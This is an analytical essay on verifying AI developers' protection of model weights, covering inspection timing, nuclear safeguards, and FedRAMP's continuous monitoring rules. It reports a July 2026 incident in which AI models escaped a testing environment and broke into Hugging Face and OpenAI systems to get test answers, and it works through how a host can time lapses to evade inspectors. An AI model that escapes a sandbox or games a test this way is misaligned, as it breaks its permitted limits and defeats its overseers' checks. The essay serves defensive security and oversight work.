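Developers are unlikely to store model weights on a website's PHP server, but an intruder could use one as a first step toward the weights. The machines that do hold weights also run a lot of shared software, and a developer's own inspectors can't check all of it for mistakes that specialists have missed or dismissed.

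### How fast AI developers change

Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 gives a rough idea of how fast one developer's systems change. Its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the average engineer there contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, or about as much every eight days as in that whole year.

More code means more chances for drift. If the same share of code weakened a control as in 2024, one month would now produce as many of these mistakes as nearly four years did then. But the share may have fallen, since a company can run automatic tests on every change, and much of the new code may never touch the systems that protect the weights. Engineers also increasingly direct and review code that Claude writes, so an assessor who interviews them may find that they know less about the details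 than engineers did in 2024.

*FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (SC Media, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. AI models escaped a restricted testing environment, exploited unknown flaws and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure to get the solutions to a test. The article doesn't describe any theft of model weights. FedRAMP's director used the incident to argue that suppliers must repair dangerous flaws within days.

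Here the attacker was software under test, whereas inspectors usually think of attackers as outsiders or disloyal staff. A testing environment that was secure enough for last year's models may not contain a more capable one, even if no engineer has changed the environment. An AI developer can therefore make its own earlier inspection out of date by training a better model. Unlike most improvements in attackers' abilities, this one is partly predictable, because the developer knows when it is about to test a new model. Brundage and colleagues propose extra reviews after major events. This risk is a good reason for such reviews, but in this case the review should come before the test.

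The filing, the incident and the October arrest of the OpenAI employee don't measure how quickly security decays. The charge concerns the employee's conduct, not how long a control had been failing. Measuring decay directly would require inspecting the same controls at an AI developer at least twice, a known interval apart, and publishing both results. A customer with two successive SOC 2 reports could roughly compare the exceptions in them, but only for the systems the reports cover.

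The figures from other industries fill only part of this gap, because none is specific to AI developers. Mandiant's figure of minus 7 days probably applies to AI developers about as well as to anyone, because even a rich company has to wait for a software maker's fix, although it can disconnect a vulnerable machine in the meantime. Such a company should make its own repairs faster than the 43-day median across thousands of ordinary organizations. The payment card percentages do not apply directly, because shops and hotels differ greatly from a company that trains AI models, but tasks that depend on someone remembering to do them probably slip first in both.

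The figures on attackers also come from a period when AI was less capable. The incidents in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) end in October 2025, and Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The working attacks on PHP came in 2026. A verifier who uses the 2025 figures to decide how often to inspect an AI developer should therefore expect attackers to be faster than those figures suggest.

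## How long a lapse can go unseen

A verifier that knows roughly how fast security decays still has to decide how often to check. More frequent checks shorten the detection delay, but by how much depends on whether lapses are accidental or deliberately timed, and on whether the checks can detect them at all.

### Waiting for the next visit

Suppose an inspector visits at fixed intervals of length *T* and finds every lapse that has begun by then. A lapse that is equally likely to begin at any time between two visits lasts *T*/2 on average before she finds it, or six months if visits are annual. Someone who knows the schedule and switches off a control just after she leaves can go undetected for almost all of *T*. An accidental lapse can last nearly as long. The engineer forgot to delete an account nine days after the March visit, and the lapse went unseen for 356 days.

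The inspector could make her visits unpredictable instead. In the simplest version, every day has the same small chance of a visit, however recent the last one was. If she averages *r* visits a year, the expected delay is 1/*r* years from any starting point, so nobody gains by timing a lapse. But with an average of one visit a year, the expected delay is twelve months, which equals the worst case under the fixed schedule and is twice that schedule's average for accidental lapses. The delay is longer because random dates leave some very long gaps, and a lapse is more likely to begin in one of those. About one lapse in seven would go unseen for more than two years.

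If visits are random, a cheating host can never be sure that an inspector won't come. A violation that takes 30 days has about an 8 percent chance of overlapping with a visit. Under the fixed schedule, that chance is zero if the host starts just after the inspector leaves.

Inspectors also miss lapses. If each visit finds the lapse with probability *p*, independently of earlier visits, the inspector needs 1/*p* visits on average. The first visit comes *T*/2 after the lapse begins, on average, and each later visit adds another *T*, so the mean delay is *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). With annual visits that each find the lapse half the time, the mean delay is 18 months. The mean rises to two years if the lapse begins just after a visit.

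A verifier can also choose an acceptable delay first and use the formula to work out how many visits it needs and how thorough they must be, as Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) suggest in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study of nuclear inspections for the European Commission. For example, annual visits that always find a lapse give an average delay of six months, as do visits every four months that each have a 50% chance of finding it.

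### Checks with a blind spot

By the same formula, an hourly check with only a one-in-ten chance of finding a lapse would still take less than ten hours on average to find it. This is true only if each check's chance of success is independent of earlier results, but misses tend to repeat. An access-list check that misses the copy of the weights on the test server at noon will miss it again at one o'clock for the same reason.

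The verifier needs to know which lapses a program misses as well as how many. Suppose a program runs every hour and a single run misses half of all lapses. If each run has an independent 50 percent chance of catching any given lapse, the mean delay is 90 minutes. If the program instead always catches one half of the lapses and never the other, it finds the first half within 30 minutes on average. The rest remain until something else finds them, such as an annual visit, which takes six months on average. The mean delay over all lapses is then about three months, and running the program every minute would barely change it. A single test on many lapses would give a 50 percent detection rate in both cases.

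The BRICKSTORM backdoor stays hidden for nearly 400 days. An hourly check would have run more than 9,000 times in that period. If each check had even a 1 percent independent chance of finding the intruder, it would be practically impossible for all of them to miss it. iTnews' *Stealthy, persistent "BRICKSTORM" spying backdoor found in network infrastructure* reports that the malware sometimes had a delay timer of months, so even close monitoring just after the break-in might have found little.

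Adding a second check that works differently helps much more than running the first one more often. If two checks each miss half of all lapses, independently of each other, together they miss a quarter. The second check could be a sensor on the network cable outside the device, or a person who walks around looking for machines that don't appear in the data.

### One surprise visit

A verifier can get some of the benefit of unpredictable visits without the very long gaps. Suppose it inspects every January 1 and can make one more visit during the year. If everyone knows the extra visit falls at midyear, a host that wants to switch off a control can do so just after either visit and have half a year before the next one.

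Now suppose the verifier picks the date at random, and the host can't tell when the visit takes place. The host is ready to start at time *s* and considers waiting one more day. If the visit falls on that day, the host avoids it and the lapse lasts until the end of the year, a gain of 1 − *s*. Otherwise the same inspection finds the lapse on the same date as before, and the lapse is a day shorter. Let *f*(*s*) be the chance of a visit per unit of time. On average, waiting lengthens the lapse if *f*(*s*)(1 − *s*) is more than 1 and shortens it if it is less. The verifier wants no starting date to be better than the others, so it sets *f*(*s*)(1 − *s*) equal to 1, which gives *f*(*s*) = 1/(1 − *s*).

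These chances add up to ln(1/(1 − *t*)) from the start of the year to time *t*. The total reaches 1 at *t* = 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63, so the surprise visit always happens by about August 19. A host that waits until then is certain to have avoided the visit, but only 1/*e* of the year remains, about 0.37, or 134 days. Every earlier start gives the same expected delay, and every later one gives less. The verifier has therefore cut the worst expected delay from 183 days to 134 without adding a visit. To pick the date, the verifier draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and visits at time 1 − *e*^(−*u*), so a draw of 0.5 means a visit on May 24.

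Diamond solved this problem for any number of visits in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982). Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, present the proof for one visit, which also shows that no other way of choosing the visit date does better. If the host starts the lapse on January 1 with probability 1/*e*, and otherwise picks a later date from a suitable distribution, the lapse goes unseen for at least 134 days on average, whatever the verifier does. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, derive the same density and the same 1/*e* as a special case of a model in which inspectors make mistakes.

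A verifier that picks from twelve evenly spaced dates gets most of the benefit of choosing from the whole calendar. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, calculated that the expected delay in detecting a lapse is 0.39 of the period with twelve possible dates and 0.37 with a hundred.

Surprise helps even more when there are several extra visits. For large numbers of visits *k*, the worst expected delay approaches 1/(2*k* + 2/3) of the period, compared with 1/(*k* + 1) for evenly spaced visits on known dates. Over a year, this gives:

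| Extra visits per year | Known, evenly spaced dates | Surprise dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 days | 134 days |
| 2 | 122 days | 78 days |
| 3 | 91 days | 55 days |
| 11 | 30 days | 16 days |

A surprise visit helps less if inspectors make mistakes. If the visit misses the lapse half the time, the worst expected delay rises to 221 days, even if the January inspection still finds everything. False alarms matter less. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, a 10 percent chance of a false alarm raises the delay only from 0.368 to 0.376 of the period. The delay rises because the host learns from a false alarm that the surprise visit is over.

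For an AI developer, the main weakness of this result is that it requires the host not to notice the visit, which Rothenstein and Zamir call a silent inspection. A host that can see the visit can either start a lapse on January 1 or wait until the inspectors leave. The delay before detection is then either the time before the visit or the time after it. These add up to a year, so at least one of them must average half a year or more, however the verifier chooses the date. A surprise visit is therefore no better than one announced for midyear. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyzes games of this sort, where the host can decide again after each visit.

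A developer's managers will almost certainly notice an on-site inspection. A remote check could go unnoticed if the verifier received records all year and the developer couldn't tell which ones it examined or when. An outside intruder may also know less than the developer about when inspectors will come, at least until the intruder can read the staff's email.

A surprise visit is also slightly slower to catch accidental lapses. A lapse that begins at a random moment goes unseen for 91 days on average with a midyear visit, but about 110 days with a surprise visit, because the gaps between visits are less even. A verifier that is mostly worried about accidental lapses should therefore space its visits evenly.

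### How much of the year is compliant

How much of the year a company spends in compliance depends on how often lapses begin as well as on the average delay. If every compliant company has the same chance of lapsing each day, the share still compliant after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*), where λ is the number of lapses a year. If 27.9 percent remain compliant after a year, as in Verizon's payment card data for 2019, λ is about 1.28, and half of the companies lapse within 6.5 months.

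Suppose also that each check finds every lapse and the company repairs it at once. With checks every *T* years, the average share of time in compliance is (1 − *e*^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*). The table uses Verizon's 2019 figure as well as its highest and lowest figures for 2015 to 2023.

| Still compliant after a year | Yearly checks | Quarterly checks | Monthly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.4% (2016) | 76% | 93% | 98% |
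| 27.9% (2019) | 56% | 86% | 95% |
| 14.3% (2023) | 44% | 79% | 92% |

How fast companies fall out of compliance strongly affects the result for yearly checks but barely affects the result for monthly ones. The monthly result is therefore more useful to a verifier of AI developers, since nobody has published how fast those developers fall out of compliance.

The assumptions are rough. Verizon's interim assessments took place some months before the annual one, so less than a year had passed since the last full check. If eight months had passed, the half-life would be 4.3 months, and companies checked yearly would be compliant only 45 percent of the time. The model also applies one half-life to every company, though the same data suggest that some keep every control in place while others lose many. It assumes that nobody notices a lapse between checks, which is too pessimistic for a company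 with a decent security team. A company counts as noncompliant if it misses a single requirement, so many of these lapses would be of little use to a thief.

Immediate repair is probably the least realistic assumption. Verizon's median time for fully fixing flaws that attackers were already using was 43 days. At the 2019 rate, a company stays compliant for about 286 days before it slips. If a program found each lapse within the hour but the company took 43 days to repair it, the company would be compliant 87 percent of the time, about the same as with quarterly checks and immediate repair. A developer that buys hourly monitoring without hiring people to act on the results may therefore gain much less than it expects.

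### The time a thief needs

The discussion so far has assumed that a shorter delay is always better and that no particular length matters. Avenhaus and Krieger contrast this with a "critical time" approach, in which an inspector succeeds only if she detects the violation within a fixed time. The critical time approach fits theft of model weights better, because stopping the thief after he has the whole file doesn't undo the theft.

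A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time to copy it depends on the speed of the connection:

| Speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A model of several terabytes takes proportionally longer. Even so, an inspector on any of the visiting schedules above would be unlikely to arrive during a fast theft. A daily check has about a 9 percent chance of falling within a transfer that takes 2.2 hours. An hourly check is certain to fall within it, on average half an hour after the start, when the thief has copied a little less than a quarter of the terabyte. Someone must then stop the transfer within the remaining hour and 43 minutes, possibly at night.

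Slower connections give the defenders more time. If a developer limits the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second of outgoing traffic, stealing a full terabyte over that route takes more than a week, so a weekly check will happen while the theft is still under way. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

### How nuclear inspectors set their timetable

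The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, bases its timetable on a similar comparison. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds of these materials, and one to three months if they are in used reactor fuel. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power plants, would take three to twelve months because the state must enrich it further.

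These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The agency uses them to work out how quickly it must detect a diversion, and therefore how often to inspect. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes an earlier edition of the glossary, which set detection goals of one month for fresh material directly usable in weapons, three months for such material in used fuel, and one year for material that needs further processing. The agency could allow longer times in states where it had concluded that everything had been declared.

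Cochran thought the goals were too loose. One month is longer than the 7 to 10 days needed to convert metal into bomb components, and he estimated that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Actual inspections were also less frequent than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted. His most important objection was that detection has to leave time for a response. Even if inspectors discovered a diversion just within the conversion time, the agency could hardly write a report and get it to the UN Security Council before the state had finished its components.

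The problem is worse for model weights because they need almost no conversion. A thief can load the files onto suitable computers and run the model. He may lack chips or have to work out the architecture, but a rival state can prepare for both in advance, just as the IAEA assumes that a state has prepared the other parts of its bomb. The weights might then be in use within hours or days of being copied, and an inspector who timed her visits to that interval would have to be on site permanently. Nuclear inspectors can also check for missing material by counting what remains in the store, with cameras and seals to help between visits, but a count would not reveal that someone had copied model weights, because the original files would all still be there.

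### What monitoring can still catch

The best time to catch an accidental lapse is before a theft, since it usually does no harm until somebody finds it. Suppose that attackers take 100 days on average to find and use an open lapse, with the same chance every day. They would exploit about 73 percent of accidental lapses before an annual inspection found them, but only about 0.5 percent with daily checks and immediate repair. The 100 days are only an illustration, but the comparison would be similar for any figure between a few weeks and a year. The benefit of daily checks disappears if the thief creates the lapse, as an insider might, because he can start copying at once.

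Monitoring can also interrupt a slow theft. Copying a terabyte at 1 megabit per second, or about 11 gigabytes a day, would take a thief 93 days, and a program that checks only for unusually large transfers might miss it on every one of them. The IAEA has a similar problem with what it calls protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts of nuclear material that add up to enough for a bomb. To detect this, it balances the accounts over a long period, and it inspects in between to catch the abrupt removal of a large amount. A developer can likewise keep a running total of the data that leaves the machines holding the weights. The total is easiest to interpret for a research cluster, which should send out little data. Machines that serve customers send out answers all day, so an extra 11 gigabytes may be hard to notice.

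If the theft succeeds, the developer may still discover it from its logs. That doesn't protect the weights, but it matters to a verifier whose agreement depends on knowing where a dangerous model can run. Two states that learn of a stolen copy can stop relying on safeguards at the original data center and start looking for the copy. This is only possible if the logs still exist, and a developer that wants to reconstruct a theft by an intruder as patient as those behind BRICKSTORM would need to keep them for well over a year, somewhere the intruder can't delete them.

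## How FedRAMP monitors cloud services continuously

FedRAMP already sets detailed continuous monitoring rules for companies that sell cloud services to the US government. The rules cover how often a company checks its own systems, how fast it should fix the problems it finds, and what it tells the agencies that use the service. Several AI companies have joined the program or applied.

### From monthly scans to the rules of 2026

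A cloud service runs on the provider's machines, so an agency that uses one has to trust the provider with its data. The White House budget office created FedRAMP in 2011, partly so that agencies wouldn't each have to vet the same services, according to *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress. In the traditional process, the provider hires an approved firm to assess the service. An agency reviews the results and authorizes the service, and FedRAMP then reviews the authorization package so that other agencies can rely on it too.

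After authorization, the provider has to keep sending evidence. FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* describes how this works on the older path, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of the federal catalog of security controls. At least once a month, the provider shares scans of its operating systems, databases and web applications, with an updated plan for fixing known problems. At least once a year, it also shares scans by an independent assessor.

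These scans mostly look for published software flaws, as FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) acknowledges. They would detect an outdated version of PHP, but not the account the engineer forgot to delete.

In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced a new path called 20x, in which the provider's systems produce much of the evidence automatically. After two rounds of pilots, FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in late June. The rules cover both 20x and the older Rev5 path for now, but FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets June 11, 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications.

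The rules sort services into four classes. Class A is a new entry-level certificate. Classes B, C and D roughly match the older low, moderate and high levels, which depend on how much harm a breach would do (limited for low, serious for moderate, and severe or catastrophic for high). Class C is the most common. The 20x path has no Class D yet, so services that handle the most sensitive data still use Rev5.

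Providers on the 20x path also report Key Security Indicators, which measure whether controls work. For the rule that two managers must approve each new account, an indicator could be the share of current accounts with two approvals on file. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* explains that the program deliberately leaves the details vague and usually sets no numbers, because services differ so much. A provider can therefore measure what matters in its own system, but two companies with the same certificate may measure quite different things. For example, a company can pass even if it never thought to count the copies of its model weights.

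### One flaw from discovery to report

Suppose an AI company sells agencies a chat service with a 20x Class C certificate. On March 1 a software update introduces a flaw in the login page that lets anyone on the internet read the agencies' stored conversations.

The company must keep looking for weaknesses, which under FedRAMP include software bugs, controls that have stopped working, and out-of-date descriptions of controls. If the checking program itself fails, the company must treat that as a weakness too. This rule is useful because a broken monitor that sends no alerts can look just like a secure system.

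A Class C provider should scan samples of similar machines at least every three days. In this example, a scan finds the flaw on March 3, and the company should evaluate it within five days. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires the company to judge whether an attacker could realistically exploit the flaw, whether an attack could reach it from the internet, and how much an attack would harm government customers. The company must also assume that attackers can automate the attack unless it has evidence that they can't.

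A machine can be reachable in this sense without its own internet connection. For example, a database on a private network is reachable if someone can type a malicious command into a public web page that passes it to the database. The company rates the harm on a scale from N0, for practically none, to N5, for debilitating effects on more than one agency. The login flaw exposes several agencies' conversations, so the company rates it N5.

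The company then has a target date, counted from the end of the evaluation. The table shows the targets for the two highest ratings.

| Rating and class | Exploitable and reachable | Exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5, Class B | 4 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| N5, Class C | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N5, Class D | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| N4, Class B | 8 days | 32 days | 64 days |
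| N4, Class C | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N4, Class D | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |

If the company finishes its evaluation on March 8, it should act by March 10, nine days after the flaw appeared. For the worst flaws, the targets for scanning, evaluation and repair add up to at most 10 days in Class C, 18 in Class B and three and a half in Class D. These totals assume that the scan can detect the flaw. That is much faster than the 43-day median in Verizon's data but still slow, because attackers often start before a fix exists.

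The company only has to bring the flaw down to a lower rating by March 10. It could switch off the affected part of the login page and repair the code later. This makes sense for flaws that have no fix yet.

The target depends heavily on the company's own judgment. If the company decides that the login flaw is not likely exploitable, the Class C target moves from 2 days to 16. FedRAMP expects most flaws that scanners find to fall into this group, and warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgments will count against a provider's certificate. Honest mistakes are harder to prevent. In 2025, for example, a careful engineer could have judged the PHP bugs not likely exploitable.

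Finally, the company must send the agencies a readable account of its flaws and repairs at least once a month. For the login flaw, this would include when the company found it, how it rated the harm, when it expects to reduce the rating further, and whether it is late. The company must leave out details that would help an attacker. If it hasn't fully dealt with the flaw within 192 days of the evaluation, it must list the flaw as an "accepted vulnerability" and explain why.

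### Continuous at several speeds

FedRAMP's rules use MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations.

| Task | Rule | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that machines work as intended (20x) | MUST | 7 days | 3 days | not yet set |
| Check that machines work as intended (Rev5) | SHOULD in B, MUST in C and D | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Check procedures and other things that aren't machines | MUST | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
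| Scan samples of similar machines | SHOULD | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| Scan everything likely to drift | SHOULD | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
| Scan everything else | SHOULD | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Evaluate a new flaw | SHOULD | 7 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| Reduce the worst reachable flaws | SHOULD | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| Report on flaws and repairs | MUST | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
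| Send a summary of the service's security | MUST | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

Most of the duties are to check and report, while the repair targets are recommendations. A Class C provider that skips its three-day check breaks a rule, but one that takes five days to reduce an N5 flaw only misses a target. The difference may be smaller in practice, because FedRAMP (2026) described all these periods as maximums in a June 16 notice and told providers to act much faster.

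Under Rev5, a Class D service must check its machines only once a month, even though its failure could be catastrophic, while a 20x Class C service must do so every three days. This should change once FedRAMP introduces Class D on the 20x path.

More frequent checks also help agencies less than they help the provider. If a control fails at a random moment, a Class C provider that checks every three days finds the lapse after a day and a half on average. An agency that relies on the monthly report learns of it after a little over two weeks on average. It would learn almost as soon if the provider checked only once a month, just before writing the report. Frequent checks still help because the provider can repair the lapse in the meantime. To inform agencies sooner, the provider has to send data more often. FedRAMP recommends that Class C providers update a machine-readable record every 14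 days. It also recommends that they treat a flaw as serious as the one in the login page as a reportable incident until they have reduced it to N3.

People mostly read quarterly summaries. According to FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), each summary covers changes to the service, accepted vulnerabilities, and plans for the next three months, and either reports incidents or states that there were none. The provider then holds a meeting where agencies can ask questions. FedRAMP asks providers to spread their summaries across the quarter, because hundreds arriving in the same week would overwhelm agencies that use many services.

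FedRAMP sets shorter deadlines in emergencies. On the evening of February 25, 2026, it emailed every provider on its marketplace about flaws in Cisco network equipment. Its *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) gave providers until 5 p.m. on February 27 to complete the required steps and report back.

The 20x path still uses independent assessors, but they concentrate on the monitoring itself. Under the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, assessors must test whether the provider's automated checks work and whether they cover every system on the provider's list. They may not rely on screenshots, except to test the process that produces them. To test a check, an assessor could add an unapproved account and see whether the check detects it. If it does, agencies have more reason to trust its later results. But like a SOC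 2 auditor, the assessor starts from a list the provider wrote, so she may miss a test server that the provider forgot to include.

### The directive that moved the deadline

FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules on flaws mandatory on June 1, 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It brought the date forward by almost six months because of an order from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

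CISA's *BOD 26-04*, issued on June 10, 2026, is a binding operational directive, which civilian federal agencies must follow. It doesn't cover national security systems. CISA wanted agencies to concentrate on the most dangerous flaws and postpone the rest, partly because attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time. For each flaw, an agency has to check whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether CISA's catalog lists the flaw as one attackers have used, whether attackers could automate the whole attack, and whether success would give them partial or total control. If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it, according to CyberScoop.

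The agency must also look for signs that someone used the flaw before the fix. CISA (2026) lists this among the directive's main actions. Installing a fix only prevents later use of the flaw, so an agency that stopped there could easily miss an intruder who was already inside.

The directive binds agencies but not their contractors, as the law firm Wiley points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It affects cloud providers through FedRAMP. FedRAMP concluded that the monthly scans most Rev5 services relied on were "insufficient" for agencies that had to comply with the directive. It made its new rules on flaws mandatory for every certified service from December 7, 2026, the date by which agencies must also start meeting CISA's deadlines. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certificates until March 7, 2027 under a corrective action plan, but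 FedRAMP will notify all agencies. After that date, it will revoke the certificates of services that don't follow the rules.

FedRAMP's rules are stricter than the directive in some respects. Providers have to consider whether an attack could reach a machine indirectly, as well as whether the machine is exposed. The target for the worst flaws in Class B is four days, compared with CISA's three, but under a separate rule, providers SHOULD use CISA's dates for any flaw in CISA's catalog. FedRAMP's notice allows exceptions to that rule for valid technical reasons.

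Some companies have resisted, saying they lacked the resources. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, was discussing these companies when he called for repairs within days, according to SC Media. On November 10, four weeks before the deadline, FedRAMP (2026) announced that it would ask providers about their progress on the change as part of a test of their emergency mailboxes.

### The Microsoft case

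Frequent checks are less useful if nobody understood the system when monitoring began. In March 2026 the American news organization ProPublica published an investigation of how FedRAMP came to authorize GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. The investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

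The Justice Department approved the service in early 2020, and the application reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. They suggested starting with the email service, but never got detailed enough diagrams even for that. FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions.

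Waterman restarted the review the next year with a new team, which managed to examine only two of the many services in GCC High. The team found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how promptly it fixed them. The reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a report on its deficiencies. Many agencies were already using it, and the reviewers worried about how a refusal would affect those agencies.

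Microsoft disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation and had never received the team's harsh findings, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. In a public reply, *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and described GCC High as "continuously monitored, annually audited." The GSA said that FedRAMP had made significant reforms since 2020, but didn't answer questions about GCC High.

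Microsoft also said that it had met the conditions of the authorization and stayed within FedRAMP's performance metrics. This could be true even if the reviewers were right, because a company can scan every server each month and fix each flaw on time without showing where it encrypts data between servers. If the original review leaves that question open, reviewers can't answer it from the monthly figures.

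A second gap concerned who worked on the systems. The Justice Department restricted work on its systems to US citizens unless it granted a waiver, but Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain them. A Justice Department employee told ProPublica that officials learned of this from its reporting in 2025, not from FedRAMP or Microsoft. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for GCC High didn't mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. A scan for software flaws would not have revealed the arrangement, because the engineers were doing authorized work.

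ProPublica didn't report that anyone had broken into GCC High through the parts reviewers couldn't see, so the case is better evidence about the limits of monitoring than about how secure it was. Chinese state hackers did steal officials' emails in 2023, but from a cheaper Microsoft government cloud, which FedRAMP had also authorized.

The 20x rules would help with some of this. A provider now has to treat an out-of-date description of its system as a flaw, and an assessor has to test how much of the system the checks cover. But the provider normally still hires and pays the assessor. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms hired by Microsoft had privately admitted to FedRAMP that they could hardly get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denied that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet. The GSA sees no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who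 meet their professional obligations.

### Who reads the reports

Agencies must review each quarterly summary. FedRAMP only recommends that they review the monthly reports on flaws, and suggests that they filter the data automatically and look mainly at overdue and accepted flaws rated above N2. A person may therefore never look at most of what a provider reports. That is probably sensible, since an agency that tried to read everything would soon stop reading carefully.

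Some agencies have struggled to keep up with much less data. GAO examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three. Agencies showed that they had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports for six of the systems, and had collected and reviewed access and activity logs for five. Most of the agencies believed they were monitoring their systems continuously. The State Department had no monthly monitoring meetings with the provider of one system, and told the auditors that the responsible teams had moved in a reorganization. More frequent data won't help an agency that has nobody assigned to read it. GAO's sample is too small to represent the whole government, and its audit ended in June 2026, before the new rules took effect.

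ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had only about two dozen employees and a yearly budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. But many agencies lack the staff to review services thoroughly, so they rely on the provider and the assessor it pays.

### What happens on failure

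FedRAMP can warn a provider's customers and revoke its certificate, but it can't fine the provider. In spring 2026 it proposed a series of steps for Rev5 providers that fail to share their monthly data or hold their monthly meeting. After the first failure, FedRAMP would ask for a corrective plan and notify all agencies. After the third, it would publish a summary of the failures. After the fifth, it would revoke the certificate and remove the service from its marketplace for at least six months. A provider could therefore miss four monthly reports in a year and keep its certificate, but it would have to go a year without a failure to clear its record.

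Losing a certificate would seriously hurt a small company that sells mainly to the government. The threat is weaker against a company whose product agencies can't easily replace. In the GCC High case, FedRAMP had strong doubts about the product and hadn't yet authorized it, but still decided that refusing would harm the agencies too much. Revoking the certificate of a product already in wide use would presumably be even harder.

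### The AI services on the list

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company to earn a full 20x Class C certificate, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). As of November 3, OpenAI's ChatGPT held a Class C certificate from the pilot phase, and Google's Gemini for Government held a Class B certificate. Anthropic had started the 20x process, along with the makers of nearly 100 other products.

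These certificates cover particular services. Perplexity's covers its enterprise product and API, and the OpenAI product on FedRAMP's list of priority AI services was ChatGPT Enterprise. Many providers also run separate commercial and federal versions of the same service, and FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives* advises agencies to check which one they use. FedRAMP doesn't require a developer to include the clusters where it trains and tests new models, so it has the same scope problem as SOC 2 reports.

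FedRAMP's ratings also give providers little reason to prioritize protecting model weights, even inside a certified service. The ratings measure harm to agencies, and a thief could copy the weights without touching the agencies' data or interrupting the service. A provider could reasonably rate a flaw that allowed only this as N1, for minimal effects, and FedRAMP sets no target date for N1 flaws. In practice, an intruder who can reach the weights can often reach customers' conversations too, which would raise the rating. But a government that wanted to protect the weights would need a scale that counted their theft as a harm.

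## What continuous monitoring of an AI developer would measure

FedRAMP rates a flaw by the harm it could do to government agencies, while monitoring for model weights would start from the files and whoever or whatever can reach them. It could track which people and programs can read the weights, what copies exist, what data leaves the machines that store the weights, which approvals staff bypass, how long flaws have gone unfixed, and where the logs have gaps. A developer can record most of this with ordinary security tools. It is harder to define measures that an insecure company can't score well on.

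### Readers and copies

To count the accounts that can open the weight files, a program gets the list from the storage system and compares it with the approvals on file and the current staff list. It raises an alarm if an account lacks an approval, belongs to someone who has left, or reads the files after months of inactivity. It misses an intruder who uses an approved engineer's login.

The number of approved accounts can also be far lower than the number of people who can get at the weights. Suppose the twelve approved accounts belong to eleven engineers and one program, which loads the model to answer customers' requests. If another 200 engineers can change that program's code, any of them could make it send the weights somewhere else. The storage system would list twelve readers, but 211 people could get at the weights. To count them all, someone has to work out which programs touch the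 weights and who controls those programs.

Monitoring should also cover AI agents, since they often work with the permissions of the engineer who started them. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had instructed them to target, as well as parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

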